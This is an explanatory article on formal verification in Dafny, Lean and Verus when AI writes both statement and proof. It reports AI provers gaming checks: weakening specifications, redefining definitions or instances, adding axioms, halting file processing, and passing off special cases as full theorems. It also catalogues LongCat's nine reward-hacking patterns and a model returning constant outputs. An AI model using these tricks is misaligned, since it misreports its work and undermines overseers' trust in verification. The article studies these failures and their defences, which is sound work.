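# Specification weakening and misformalization when AI writes both the statement and the proof

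## What a proof checker guarantees, and what depends on the statement

Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification or that a theorem follows from its axioms. Somebody writes a formal statement, which is a theorem or specification in a language with exact rules, and then a proof of it. Software called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof. An accepted proof covers every case, so it gives a much stronger guarantee than successful tests, which cover only the cases somebody thought to try.

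The method has stayed niche because proofs take far more human labour than the programs do. Language models are reducing that labour. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, gave off-the-shelf models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had AI agents write and verify security software, on the reasoning that agents produce code faster than people can review it and that a prover can check it instead.

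A proof checker checks whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement means what was intended. An AI system that writes the statement, or can edit it, can therefore pass the check without doing the intended work. One way is specification weakening, which replaces a specification with one that more programs satisfy. Another is misformalization, where the formal statement differs in meaning from its informal source, often because of a misunderstanding.

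### A sorting method and its specification

Dafny is a programming language with a verifier built in. Smith and Tinelli (2020), in *More Reasoning about Programs with Arrays in Dafny*, a set of lecture notes, develop a method that sorts an array of integers in place. A version of it, with other variable names and a more compact kind of loop, looks like this:

```dafny
method SelectionSort(a: array<int>)
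  modifies a
  ensures forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < a.Length ==> a[p] <= a[q]
  ensures multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
{
  for n := 0 to a.Length
    invariant multiset(a[..]) == multiset(old(a[..]))
    invariant forall p, q :: 0 <= p < q < n ==> a[p] <= a[q]
    invariant forall p, q :: 0 <= p < n <= q < a.Length ==> a[p] <= a[q]
  {
    var small := n;
    for k := n + 1 to a.Length
      invariant n <= small < k
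      invariant forall p :: n <= p < k ==> a[small] <= a[p]
    {
      if a[k] < a[small] { small := k; }
    }
    a[n], a[small] := a[small], a[n];
  }
}
```

The lines between the method's name and the first opening brace are the specification. A precondition (`requires`) is what the program may assume about its inputs. This method has none, so it must work on every array. A postcondition (`ensures`) is what the program must guarantee about its result. The two postconditions here are that no element may be larger than one that comes after it, and that the array must end up with the same elements it had at the start, each as many times as before. A multiset is a set that keeps count of duplicates, and `old` refers to the value on entry. The line `modifies a` permits the method to change the array.

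The implementation, the code that runs, is between the braces. It finds the smallest element not yet in place, swaps it to the front of the unsorted part, and repeats. The `invariant` lines never run. They are part of the proof. Each states a condition that holds whenever the loop begins a new round, and Dafny uses them to derive the postconditions for arrays of any length. Smith and Tinelli also show the method without the invariant that everything before position `n` is no larger than everything from `n` onward. Dafny then reports an error even though the code is correct, and adding one more line of proof fixes it.

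Rejection can therefore mean that the program is wrong or that the proof is unfinished. Acceptance means that the method meets both postconditions on every array. According to the official Dafny guide, it also means that the method terminates and never causes a run-time error, such as reading outside the array.

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant popular with mathematicians, expresses the same claim as a theorem about a function `sort`:

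```lean
theorem sort_correct (xs : List Int) :
    (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs := by
  sorry
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement: for every list of integers `xs`, the output of `sort` is in ascending order and is a permutation of `xs`. The proof comes after `:=`, where `sorry` marks a missing proof. The implementation is in the separate definition of `sort`. A Lean function returns a new list and does not change the original, so the theorem does not need `modifies` or `old`. A precondition becomes a hypothesis, an extra assumption before the colon. Bursuc and colleagues give one task, adding two binary numbers, in both styles. The version for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, has a `requires` clause that restricts both inputs to zeros and ones, and the Lean version expresses the same condition as two hypotheses.

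Dafny and Verus check proofs differently from Lean. *Software Specification*, from Técnico Lisboa, describes how Dafny translates a program into an intermediate language, Boogie, which generates verification conditions. These are formulas whose truth guarantees that the program meets its specification, and an external solver, usually Z3, tries to prove them automatically. Verus also hands its conditions to a solver. The user supplies hints such as invariants and never sees a complete proof. In Lean, the user or a model builds the proof with commands called tactics. This produces a proof term, a full record of the argument, which a small program called the kernel checks. According to *What is the kernel?*, a small kernel lets one extract the proof term and verify it without trusting Lean's more elaborate features. A Dafny user has to trust the translation and the solver. That difference may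 be shrinking, since *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports that AI agents built verified checkers for solvers' output and used them to remove Z3 from the software that Verus users must trust, at least for the programs in the evaluation. Checkers can have bugs too. Lean (2026) fixed one in July that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any theorem. Patching a checker can fix such a bug, but it cannot correct a statement that means the wrong thing.

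### What acceptance leaves open

When Dafny accepts the sorting method, it has established that the method satisfies the specification in the file. If that specification differs from the intended one, the proof is still valid, but it proves a different claim. The Dafny guide explains that Dafny proves that code matches its annotations, assuming the annotations are correct, so the burden of writing bug-free code becomes one of writing bug-free annotations. The guide argues that this is worthwhile because annotations tend to be shorter and more direct than code. This is clearly true for sorting, where the postcondition takes two lines and the code is a pair of nested loops.

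Lean's documentation separates the same two issues, whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. The Lean manual lists increasingly rigorous checks, from tick marks in the editor to a tool called comparator, which builds a proof in an isolated environment and compares the proved theorem with a copy that the user wrote in a trusted file. The stricter checks guard even against proofs designed to mislead, and the manual includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. All the checks assume that the formal statement has its intended meaning. The manual lists human error in the trusted file as a risk that remains even after comparator has run, and it advises anyone in doubt to investigate the statement and every definition it refers to. For `sort_correct`, that includes the definition of ≤. Lean lets a file define its own meaning for ≤ on integers. If an earlier line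 made the relation hold between any two integers, the theorem would look exactly the same, but every list would satisfy its requirement of ascending order.

In mathematics, there are more steps between intention and verdict. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) follows a problem from its informal wording through the Lean statement, the proof and the kernel's verdict to the score that a laboratory reports. The paper places the "trust boundary" at the kernel, which guarantees only that the proof establishes the formal statement. The informal problem may be false, the translation may lose a condition, and the scoring may have loopholes.

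The compression program lean-zip shows the gap in working software. In *Lean*, the language's chief architect, de Moura (2026), described how a general-purpose AI had produced it by converting the C library zlib to Lean, and had proved the code correct for every possible input. Within weeks, *who watches the watchers* (2026) reported a denial-of-service flaw. Testing with a fuzzer, a tool that bombards programs with malformed inputs, had revealed that the archive reader passes on a size field from the ZIP file without validating it. The flaw does not refute the proofs, because their theorems did not cover how the program should handle a false size field.

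### Weaker and stronger specifications

A specification defines the set of programs that meet it. The Dafny guide illustrates this with a method for absolute values whose only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. A body that always returns 0 meets this specification. One specification is weaker than another if its set includes all of the other's programs and more.

Write a specification as a pair (P, Q), where P is a condition on the input x and Q relates the input x to the output y. A program meets (P, Q) if, for every x that satisfies P, it terminates with some y such that Q(x, y) holds. Specification (P′, Q′) is weaker than (P, Q) if every program that meets (P, Q) also meets (P′, Q′). This happens when

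- P′ implies P, and
- P′ and Q together imply Q′.

To see why, take a program that meets (P, Q) and an input x that satisfies P′. Since P′ implies P, the program terminates on x with an output y for which Q(x, y) holds. Together, P′(x) and Q(x, y) imply Q′(x, y). *Theory of Programs* (2015) states a close relative of this result in terms of sets: an implementation remains correct if the set of permitted inputs shrinks and the set of permitted input-output pairs grows. The converse also holds if at least one program meets (P, Q) and programs may crash or run forever on inputs outside P. If either implication failed at some input, one could take a program that meets (P, Q) and change its behavior on that input alone, so that it still meets (P, Q) but violates (P′, Q′).

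The terminology is confusing because a narrower precondition is logically stronger but makes the specification weaker. The program can assume more about its inputs, so it has to do less.

In the sorting example, P is "true" and Q is the conjunction of the two `ensures` lines. Loosening Q or narrowing P weakens the specification. Replacing both postconditions with `ensures true` loosens Q completely, so a method that does nothing passes. The same method passes if the postconditions are kept and `requires a.Length == 0` is added, because an empty array is already sorted and has its original elements. The table compares these specifications, and a milder one that drops only the multiset line, on four programs. Each program is given whatever loop invariants its proof needs.

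| Specification | Selection sort | Writes 0 into every cell | Does nothing | Runs forever unless the array is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order, same elements | accepted | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| In order | accepted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| `ensures true` | accepted | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| `requires a.Length == 0`, both original postconditions | accepted | accepted | accepted | accepted |

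The bottom row is the weakest, but a reader who looks only at the `ensures` lines would miss this because they contain all the original postconditions.

Verifying a method's callers can expose a weakened specification. Dafny requires every caller to prove the method's precondition, so a program that passes a full array to this method will fail verification. A caller that needs a sorted array will also fail if the postcondition is only `ensures true`, because Dafny checks callers against the method's postcondition and ignores its body. These checks cover only verified code, and an AI system that also writes the callers can weaken their specifications to match.

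Specification weakening is the reverse of refinement, the process by which software development normally moves from an abstract specification to a more concrete one or to a program. *Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) bases its account of refinement on weakening the precondition and strengthening the postcondition.

For theorems the ordering is simpler: a theorem is weaker than another if the other implies it. Adding a hypothesis or dropping part of the conclusion weakens a theorem. Deleting a hypothesis strengthens it and may make it false. (Ammanamanchi and colleagues use "weaker" more loosely and list missing hypotheses among the errors that leave a statement weaker than intended.) Many misformalizations are neither weaker nor stronger than the intended statement, such as a specification that requires descending order instead of ascending order. A stronger specification isn't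 always better, since `ensures false` is stronger than every other postcondition and no sorting method can meet it. The aim is a faithful statement, one with the same meaning as its informal source.

### Who writes the statement and who writes the proof

In the most cautious arrangement, a person writes the statement and an AI system writes the proof, along with the program if there is one. If the system can edit the whole file, it can still change the theorem. Bursuc and colleagues therefore blocked their models from altering specifications. They also used a script to search the answers for other bypasses, such as `assume(false)`, a line that adds a contradiction to the assumptions and so makes everything provable. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* also protects the specifications from its agents. Once the system can't change the statement, the remaining risk is that the person wrote it incorrectly.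 If the specification is careless, the system can satisfy it with a trivial solution.

Often, though, one AI system writes the statement and another proves it. Bursuc and colleagues produced much of their benchmark this way. Models translated specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean, or derived them from informal descriptions (autoformalization), and other runs then attempted the programs and proofs. A prover that receives a fixed statement cannot change it, but any translation errors carry over into what it proves. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successful solutions by hand, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. Some of the weak Lean specifications came from the original sources rather than from translation. Separating the two roles removes the translator's incentive to weaken the statement, unless its reward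 depends on whether the prover succeeds.

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that this translation is the only step that still needs a judge, since Lean checks the proof automatically and no formal test can settle whether the theorem is the one somebody meant. Miranda is right about which step to watch but doesn't supply a reliable judge for it, and grants that several judges can be confidently wrong together. Bursuc and colleagues had used a language model to compare translations with their sources, and their sample still contained the faults.

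An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof can fail in any of these ways. It can choose a weak statement from the start, or switch to an easier one when the proof turns out to be hard. It can adopt assumptions that no case satisfies, which makes the claim vacuously true. It can also misread the task and put the same misreading into both the program and the specification, in which case the checker accepts a proof that the program meets the specification.

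A specification and its implementation can share a misreading without any bad intent, and *SWE-Proof* (2026) suggests that faulty specifications are a serious obstacle even for agents that are trying to get the answer right. Agents in that study repaired real-world software issues. Writing their own specification and verifying an implementation against it before submitting a repair did not help them. When given a correct specification, they resolved 96.2% of the issues using the verification tool Nagini, 95.2% using Lean and 94.0% using Velvet, up from 85.0%. Part of that gain came from learning which functions the repair concerned, but agents given the specification still did 6.9 points better, on average, than agents given only that information. For agents that wrote their own specification, requiring the implementation to verify and match the submitted repair changed the results by at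 most 1.6 points.

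## Changing the theorem while proving it

Statement alteration occurs when a prover receives a formal statement S, returns a valid proof of a different statement S′, and gets credit for S. The proof checker correctly accepts the proof, because the file contains S′. The error comes afterwards, when a person or a scoring script records S as proved.

Replacing S with S′ is harmless if S′ implies S, because one extra step of proof would recover S. Otherwise, the proof of S′ does not establish S. For example, adding the hypothesis `xs.length ≤ 1` to the Lean theorem `sort_correct` from the previous section makes it true even of a function that returns its input unchanged.

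In *FORMATHEORIA*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the usual proving task as Γ ⊢ p : τ, where τ is the target statement, p is the proof, and Γ is the context that gives the statement its meaning, including imported libraries and earlier definitions. Whoever sets the task supplies Γ and τ, and the prover should supply only p.

A prover that edits the theorem's text changes τ. It might add a hypothesis, as above, or drop the requirement that the output contain the same elements as the input.

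A prover can also leave the text alone and change a definition that the text depends on, which changes Γ. The redefined ≤ in the previous section, which held between any two integers, is an example. Similarly, a Dafny specification might read `ensures Sorted(a)`, with `Sorted` defined elsewhere in the file. Redefining `Sorted(a)` as `true` removes the requirement without changing the `ensures` line.

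In a third form, the prover proves a special case and presents it as S. For example, a proof about lists without repeated elements might appear under the heading "correctness of sorting". The swap occurs in the description of the result, so it can also happen in ordinary written mathematics, where there is no formal file to check the description against.

A prover can change S without intending to cheat. Klingner, Bladek and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean*, compared 14 language models and guarded against "hallucinated modifications" to the problems. A prover may also change S because S is false as written, and then repairing it is the only honest way to prove anything. The repaired statement may be good mathematics, but proving it does not prove S.

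### How often provers alter statements

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) give the clearest measurement in *GAR*, where they trained two models against each other. One combined pairs of existing problems into harder ones, which an autoformalizer translated into Lean. The other, the prover, wrote 16 proofs for each. When they trained without a penalty for modifying the given statement, the rate at which the prover tried to do so rose from 42.94% at step 0 to 74.11% at step 4.

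The full training method cut the prover's reward from 1 to 0.5 if it had modified the statement, and reduced the other model's reward in proportion to how often its problems led to modifications. Wang and colleagues chose not to ban modifications outright. They argue that provers trained to reason at length learn to correct themselves, and that a strict ban would suppress this skill and lower accuracy. Without a ban, though, a prover could still earn half the full reward for a modified statement. The measured rate of modification counts both repairs of faulty translations and evasions of hard problems, so it doesn't show how much of it is evasion.

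There is evidence that models change the theorem when writing informal proofs, but no figure for how often. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave research-level problems to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. They found that models sometimes subtly changed the problem while producing a plausible proof, a failure they call "problem modification". The altered version might assume more than the original problem, claim less, cover fewer cases, or swap one quantifier for another. A model might also prove only a special case and pass it off as the full theorem. A changed quantifier is easy to overlook because the wording can stay nearly the same. For example, "for every number there is a larger prime" is true, but "there is a prime larger than every number" is false.

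This setting has no proof checker, so QED relies on other agents. A verifying agent sees the original problem and the finished proof, but none of the prover's reasoning. One of its tasks is to compare the original problem word by word with the version in the proof. In one configuration, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, it would still accept 17 correct ones in a row about one time in twenty. The experiment also tested the whole verification process, so it does not show how much comparing the problem statements contributed.

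### Nine patterns in a reward-hacking prover

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how the score is computed. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) reports a severe case in a prover with 560 billion parameters, which was rewarded during training when its Lean proofs passed an automatic check. Around the 80th training step, its pass rate on the training problems surged, and the team investigated.

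The check confirmed that Lean accepted the file and that the target theorem in it matched the original. The model could edit everything else. This freedom was useful because provers often need to add helper lemmas, smaller results that they prove first and then use. On PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems, the finished model solved 28.9% when it first sketched a proof out of separate lemmas and 10.4% when it wrote the whole proof directly, with the same limit on attempts. But the same freedom had also let the model add things other than lemmas.

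The team sorted what it found into nine patterns, which fall into four broad families.

Two of the patterns leave the real theorem unproved. In one, the model replaces the theorem with a trivial one of the same name. In the other, it inserts a command that makes Lean stop processing the file before it reaches the theorem. A simple search would still find the theorem in that case, because the original text remains in the file.

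Three patterns change what the theorem's words mean. The model redefines a concept that the theorem uses, alters a definition that came with the problem, or supplies a new "instance". In Lean, an instance is a declaration that determines what a symbol such as ≤ means for a particular type. The team's example is a competition problem about a nonempty set of positive integers that contains every positive divisor of 2025ⁿ − 15ⁿ whenever it contains n. The task is to prove that the set contains all positive integers. An instance under which every number divides every other makes the conclusion immediate.

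Two other patterns add assumptions, one as an axiom and the other as a file-level variable, which Lean can attach to a theorem as an extra hypothesis.

The remaining two tricks interfere with how Lean processes the code. The model defines new syntax and macros to get around the normal checks, or marks code as exempt from safety checks so that an argument can rely on its own conclusion. Both tricks can fake the proof without changing the theorem, so they don't necessarily alter the statement, but the same defences often have to deal with both fake proofs and altered statements.

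To detect these patterns, the team wrote a small parser that turns a Lean file into an abstract syntax tree, a nested outline that records which parts of the text are imports, definitions, theorem statements and proofs. A program then compares the original problem's tree with the submission's and looks for suspicious additions. Because the tree records the type of each piece of text, the program can recognize a command to stop reading or a new instance wherever it appears. The team added this check to the reward and resumed training from step 80.

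### Strict success and hack rate

A pass rate doesn't detect this sort of failure, because it counts a fake proof as a success. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT thesis on training models to write verified Dafny programs, uses two more informative measures. An output is a strict success if the verifier accepts it, it preserves the specification, and it contains no forbidden constructs. If the ordinary check accepts A of N attempts and the strict test accepts T, the strict success rate is T/N, and the hack rate, which is the share of accepted outputs that fail the strict test, is (A − T)/A.

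The LongCat team compared two versions of its model on 1,024 training problems. One was trained with the faulty reward until step 100, and the other resumed from step 80 with the repaired reward and was trained until step 96. In the table, the syntax-tree check is the strict test, and the hack rates are calculated from the team's counts.

| | Faulty reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
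| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem also matches | 999 | 702 |
| The syntax-tree check also passes | 286 | 499 |
| Strict success rate | 27.9% | 48.7% |
| Hack rate among outputs that passed the original check | 71.4% | 28.9% |

On the original check, the model trained with the faulty reward has a pass rate of 97.6%, against 68.6% for the other model. But on the strict test, it solves a little over half as many problems as the other model. Requiring outputs to match the target theorem removed only four of its 1,003 outputs. Nearly all of the hacking was in parts of the file that this comparison did not cover.

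A rising hack rate does not by itself mean that a model is getting worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a formal account of training in which a program such as a proof checker supplies the reward. It splits the probability of acceptance, p, into a correct part and a hacked part:

p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share is q = p_H / p.

Training on acceptance alone rewards p, so shifting probability between p_G and p_H does not change the reward. Suppose acceptance rises from 40% to 80%, with correct outputs rising from 36% to 48% and hacked outputs from 4% to 32%. The hacked share of accepted outputs rises from 10% to 40%, but the model also solves more problems correctly. The paper distinguishes this from a stricter sense of reward hacking, in which the reward rises while correctness falls. The stricter sense comes from earlier work that calls a reward hackable if it ranks some pair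 of models in the opposite order from the true goal. The two LongCat models are such a pair if the syntax-tree check is a fair guide to correctness.

Both of Tan's measures depend on the strict test. The hack rate will be too low if the test misses a trick, and too high if it forbids something that legitimate proofs also use. The 28.9% that remained after the repair could include leftover hacks, harmless constructs that the parser doesn't allow, or both.

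### Ways to protect the statement

The simplest protection is to keep the prover's copy of the statement from reaching the checker. Klingner and colleagues extract the proof from each response, attach it to the statement in their own dataset and compile the result. This discards any change the model made to the theorem. Lean reads files from top to bottom, so text in the proof can't change the meaning of a statement above it. But the extracted text can contain more than a proof. For example, it might end the proof and then introduce another theorem.

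Changing the theorem is a particular concern in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), because the agents rewrite their own code. Whether or not the agents report success, a program they can't edit rechecks each proof against its own copy of the statement. It also rejects any proof containing a command that starts a new declaration. As a result, the prover can't put definitions or separate lemmas before the theorem and has to state intermediate results inside the proof, which can be awkward in long arguments.

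Text comparison gives the prover more freedom. The prover returns a whole file, and a script checks that the protected text is unchanged. How well this works depends on how much text the script protects. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (Viennot, Baudart and Lelarge, 2026) describes a system for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, that requires the file to stay the same from its first line to the end of the statement. New definitions can then come only after the statement, where they can't affect it. The system also checks for axioms and unfinished proofs, recompiles the file in a clean directory and uses Rocq to list the assumptions behind the theorem.

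Viennot and colleagues also forbid new imports, because an imported file can hide a redefinition. But some of Rocq's automatic proof methods need an import, so the system can reject a valid proof that uses them. When the researchers' tool loaded these methods in advance, agents gained 99 successes and lost 5 over 488 attempts at competition problems. Some of the gain may have come from having the methods ready to use, but the result suggests that a strict text rule can noticeably understate what a prover can do. A narrower rule can be too lenient, as LongCat's original check showed, because a script that protects only the theorem's own text misses every change to the context.

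Syntax-tree comparison sits between these approaches. It can ignore comments and line breaks, and it lets a prover add lemmas while still checking for forbidden constructs. It will miss any trick its designers did not anticipate, and the LongCat team based its nine patterns on the output of a single prover. A deeper limitation is that a syntax tree records which names a statement uses but not what they refer to. Lean resolves names and symbols in a later step called elaboration, which turns the text into an explicit term. Lean can therefore elaborate identical trees in two files into different statements, for instance if one file opens a namespace in which a short name has another meaning.

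Comparing statements after elaboration solves this problem. One method is to compute a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved statement in its elaborated form and recompute it later. If the hash differs, the statement has changed. The hash must also cover every definition the statement depends on, directly or indirectly. Otherwise, because the statement refers to definitions only by name, someone could change a definition without changing the hash.

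This kind of protection matters most in a large project that many agents extend over a long period. Nie and colleagues used AI agents to formalize major parts of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose proof is spread over hundreds of papers and books. They produced more than 994,000 lines of Lean in about seven months. An unnoticed change to one early statement could affect thousands of later results, so the workflow stores approved declarations in a persistent library and protects them from alteration. It can't lock every statement from the start because the published sources contain mistakes and define the same objects in different ways, and some formal statements have to change before they fit together. A hash shows that a statement has changed, but a person or a reviewing agent still has to decide whether the change was a correction. A matching hash also doesn't show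 that the proof is valid.

SafeVerify, an open-source checker for Lean, compares elaborated statements and rechecks the proofs. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) uses it for a benchmark of 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. A model succeeds if it proves a conjecture or its negation. Each attempt uses three containers, which are isolated environments without network access. The model works in the agent container, and only its Lean source code leaves that container. The compile container, which has a clean installation of Lean, compiles the code separately because a Lean file can run arbitrary programs during compilation. The scorer container then compares the result with a trusted copy of the conjecture.

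SafeVerify requires the submission to contain a theorem with the same name and elaborated statement as the trusted copy. Definitions must also be identical, except where the trusted copy contains a `sorry` for the model to replace. This exception is useful for verified programs, where a theorem such as `sort_correct` depends on `sort`, which the model may have to write, and on ≤, which it should not change. SafeVerify also allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

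Finally, SafeVerify runs every submitted declaration through a fresh copy of Lean's kernel. This guards against fake proofs as well as altered statements, because code that extends Lean can insert declarations the kernel has never checked. A system that relies on the compiler to report problems is vulnerable to compiler bugs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report that a trained prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, exploited such a bug in Lean 4.9.0.

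Of the protections described here, replay against a separate copy leaves a prover the fewest loopholes while still permitting helper lemmas. It depends on the kernel, SafeVerify itself and the isolation of the containers. A kernel bug like the one that Lean fixed in July could let a false proof through. Adamczewski tested SafeVerify by running one model's submissions, those of Claude Opus 4.8, through comparator, a similar tool that the Lean manual recommends. SafeVerify had accepted solutions to 147 conjectures. Comparator rejected five of these, all for conjectures with an unusual defect in their formal statements, and accepted two that SafeVerify had rejected only because it ran out of computing resources. The total fell slightly, to 144. Future versions of the benchmark will use comparator.

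### When the protected statement is wrong

All of these methods compare the prover's statement with a reference. If the reference is wrong, they require the prover's statement to contain the same error. In *OEIS Open*, an AI agent had translated the conjectures into Lean, and Adamczewski used the translations without checking them further. An earlier project had solved 44 of them, and human reviewers found no misformalizations in that group. Adamczewski still thinks it likely that some of the 492 are misformalized and that these are easier to solve than faithful translations. If a model proved one of these, SafeVerify would correctly confirm the proof of the formal statement, and the benchmark would count the original conjecture as resolved.

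Freezing statements before anyone has reviewed them could therefore preserve many mistakes. In a pilot study by Nie and colleagues, only six of ten translations from the mathematical literature were correct without review, though ten items are too few for a reliable error rate.

Sometimes the right response is to change the theorem. When the LongCat team evaluated its model on public benchmarks, it checked whether the official Lean statements matched the original problems and replaced those that did not with versions written by its own model. Two language models voted on whether the statements matched. The team made the replacements in a separate step, unlike a prover that changes the theorem partway through a proof. But the replacements are only as reliable as the two models' judgments, and the team's scores on those problems do not measure success on the official statements.

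A prover can also exploit a bad statement without changing it. Tan's Dafny models learned to do this with specifications that were too weak to require the intended programs. Checking that the specifications were unchanged would not have caught this.

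## Specifications too weak to require the intended program

A specification can be too weak when first written. A program that does the wrong thing can then satisfy it without any change to the specification, and the proof checker will accept the program. One such flaw is an underconstrained postcondition. Let I(x, y) mean that y is an output the specification's author would want for input x. In a specification (P, Q), the postcondition Q is underconstrained if some input x satisfies P and some output y satisfies Q(x, y) but not I(x, y). The absolute-value method in the Dafny guide has this flaw because its postcondition permits 0 and 17, as well as 3, for the input −3.

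Specification leakage is a different flaw, in which the specification contains the answer in a form that a program can copy or call. Q may agree with I on every input, so every accepted program is correct, but a model can write one without working out the solution. An underconstrained postcondition is a problem both for people who need working software and for people who want to measure or train a model's ability to write programs. Leakage is mainly a problem for the people measuring or training models, because a pass no longer shows that ability. People who need working software lose little from it unless the copied version is slow.

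### The empty list in LC0033

Bursuc and colleagues describe a clear case of an underconstrained postcondition from their vericoding benchmark. Task LC0033 is to write a Lean function that sorts a list of integers and removes duplicates. The task comes from CLEVER, an earlier Lean benchmark, and needed no translation, so the flaw was in the original. With shorter names, the specification requires the following of the output `r` for an input list `xs`:

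```lean
(∀ x, x ∈ r ↔ x ∈ xs ∧ r.count x = 1) ∧ r.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

The specification requires that x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result, and that the result be in ascending order. A model answered with a function that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted its proof, even though the specification reads like a description of sorting and removing duplicates.

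The proof is valid. No x is in the empty list, so the left side of `↔` is always false. The right side requires x to occur once, but every x occurs zero times in the empty list, so the right side is always false too. Two false statements are equivalent, so the first condition holds for every x. The second condition also holds, because an empty list has no elements out of order.

From left to right, the equivalence requires every value in the result to come from the input and to occur only once. From right to left, it requires any input value that occurs once in the result to be in the result, which is true of every list. Only this second direction could have forced the program to keep all the input values, so the equivalence also accepts results that leave some out.

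The specification therefore accepts every ascending list without duplicates whose values come from the input. There is one such list for each subset of the input's distinct values, so an input with n distinct values has 2ⁿ accepted outputs. The expected output in the task's example test is [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], but the specification also accepts 63 other outputs for the same input.

The repair is to separate the condition on which values appear from the condition on how often they appear:

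```lean
(∀ x, x ∈ r ↔ x ∈ xs) ∧ (∀ x, x ∈ r → r.count x = 1) ∧
  r.Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

The first condition now determines the set of values, the second rules out repeats, and the third determines the order, so exactly one list passes for each input. Two shorter repairs look plausible but fail. The table compares all four versions on the input [3, 1, 3]. Each condition applies to every integer x, and the result must also be in ascending order.

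| Condition on x | Accepted outputs |
|---|---|
| Original: `x ∈ r ↔ (x ∈ xs ∧ r.count x = 1)` | [], [1], [3], [1, 3] |
| Moved parentheses: `(x ∈ r ↔ x ∈ xs) ∧ r.count x = 1` | none |
| Shorter equivalence: `x ∈ xs ↔ r.count x = 1` | [1, 3], [1, 3, 7, 7] and infinitely many others |
| Repaired: `(x ∈ r ↔ x ∈ xs) ∧ (x ∈ r → r.count x = 1)` | [1, 3] |

If the parentheses are moved, the specification requires every integer to occur once in the result, which no finite list can satisfy. The shorter equivalence allows [1, 3, 7, 7] because 7 is not in the input and occurs twice, so both sides are false for 7.

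LC0033 has a flaw in a single line, and many specifications are much longer. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) reports a median specification length of 16 lines in DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, and 117 lines for the real-world software in SWE-Proof.

Some specifications in the vericoding benchmark have larger gaps. One Lean task is meant to specify the convolution of two lists of numbers. Its theorem constrains only the length of the output, so a program that returns the right number of zeros satisfies it.

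It is hard to say how common such gaps are. Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and source, and found that roughly 9% of the specifications were too weak. A source with 59 tasks counted as much as one with hundreds, so the 9% is not an estimate of the share of weak specifications in the whole benchmark.

FVAPPS, a set of 4,006 Lean tasks, has weaker specifications than the other Lean tasks and allows more trivial solutions. GPT-5 solved 38.0% of the FVAPPS tasks, compared with 17.9% of the other Lean tasks. But Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on FVAPPS, where it solved 4.0% of the tasks, compared with 11.9% of the others. Weak specifications do not raise every model's score, perhaps because a model still has to find a trivial solution and prove that it meets the specification. Some FVAPPS tasks are also harder because they require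 several functions that work together.

### Training on flawed specifications

Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks like these. He used Dafny tasks derived from APPS, a collection of programming problems, with 618 for training and 265 for validation. Each prompt contained a description of the problem in words, a formal specification, any helper functions, and a method with an empty body. The model wrote eight solutions for each training task, and training made the solutions that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

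A solution earned a reward of 1 if Dafny verified it and 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify. It earned 0 if it failed to compile, changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause, or used a bypass such as `assume false`.

The average validation reward rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500. Over those last 70 steps, the training reward rose from 0.595 to 0.752, which suggests overfitting.

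These figures include partial credit, so they can be higher than the share of solutions that verified. If a share v verified and all the others compiled, the average reward would be v + 0.1(1 − v), so a reward of 0.581 would give v ≈ 0.534. If none of the others compiled, v would be 0.581. So between 53% and 58% of the validation solutions verified at the peak, up from at most 2.2% before training.

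To find out what lay behind the rise, Tan read the solutions to five validation prompts, which the training run had logged at every checkpoint. The solutions that verified were often very short, and over time the model settled into nearly the same text for each prompt. One of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, had an underconstrained postcondition. With shorter names, the task and the model's solution look like this:

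```dafny
method Pack(n: int, k: int, sizes: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires ValidInput(n, k, sizes)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

The program always returns 0 without reading the list. It meets the specification because the postcondition requires only a non-negative number.

Another task, Farm-area, leaked its answer:

```dafny
function AreaLeft(a: int, b: int): int
  requires ValidFarm(a, b)
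{
  a * b - a - b + 1
}

method Farm(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  requires ValidFarm(a, b)
  ensures r == AreaLeft(a, b)
  ensures r >= 0
{
  r := AreaLeft(a, b);
}
```

The specification defines the correct result with a function that Dafny can also run, so the method only has to call that function to return the right output for every valid input. This leak matters little here because the formula equals (a − 1)(b − 1), and a programmer who worked it out from the description would write an equally short program. It would matter more in a task that required a real algorithm.

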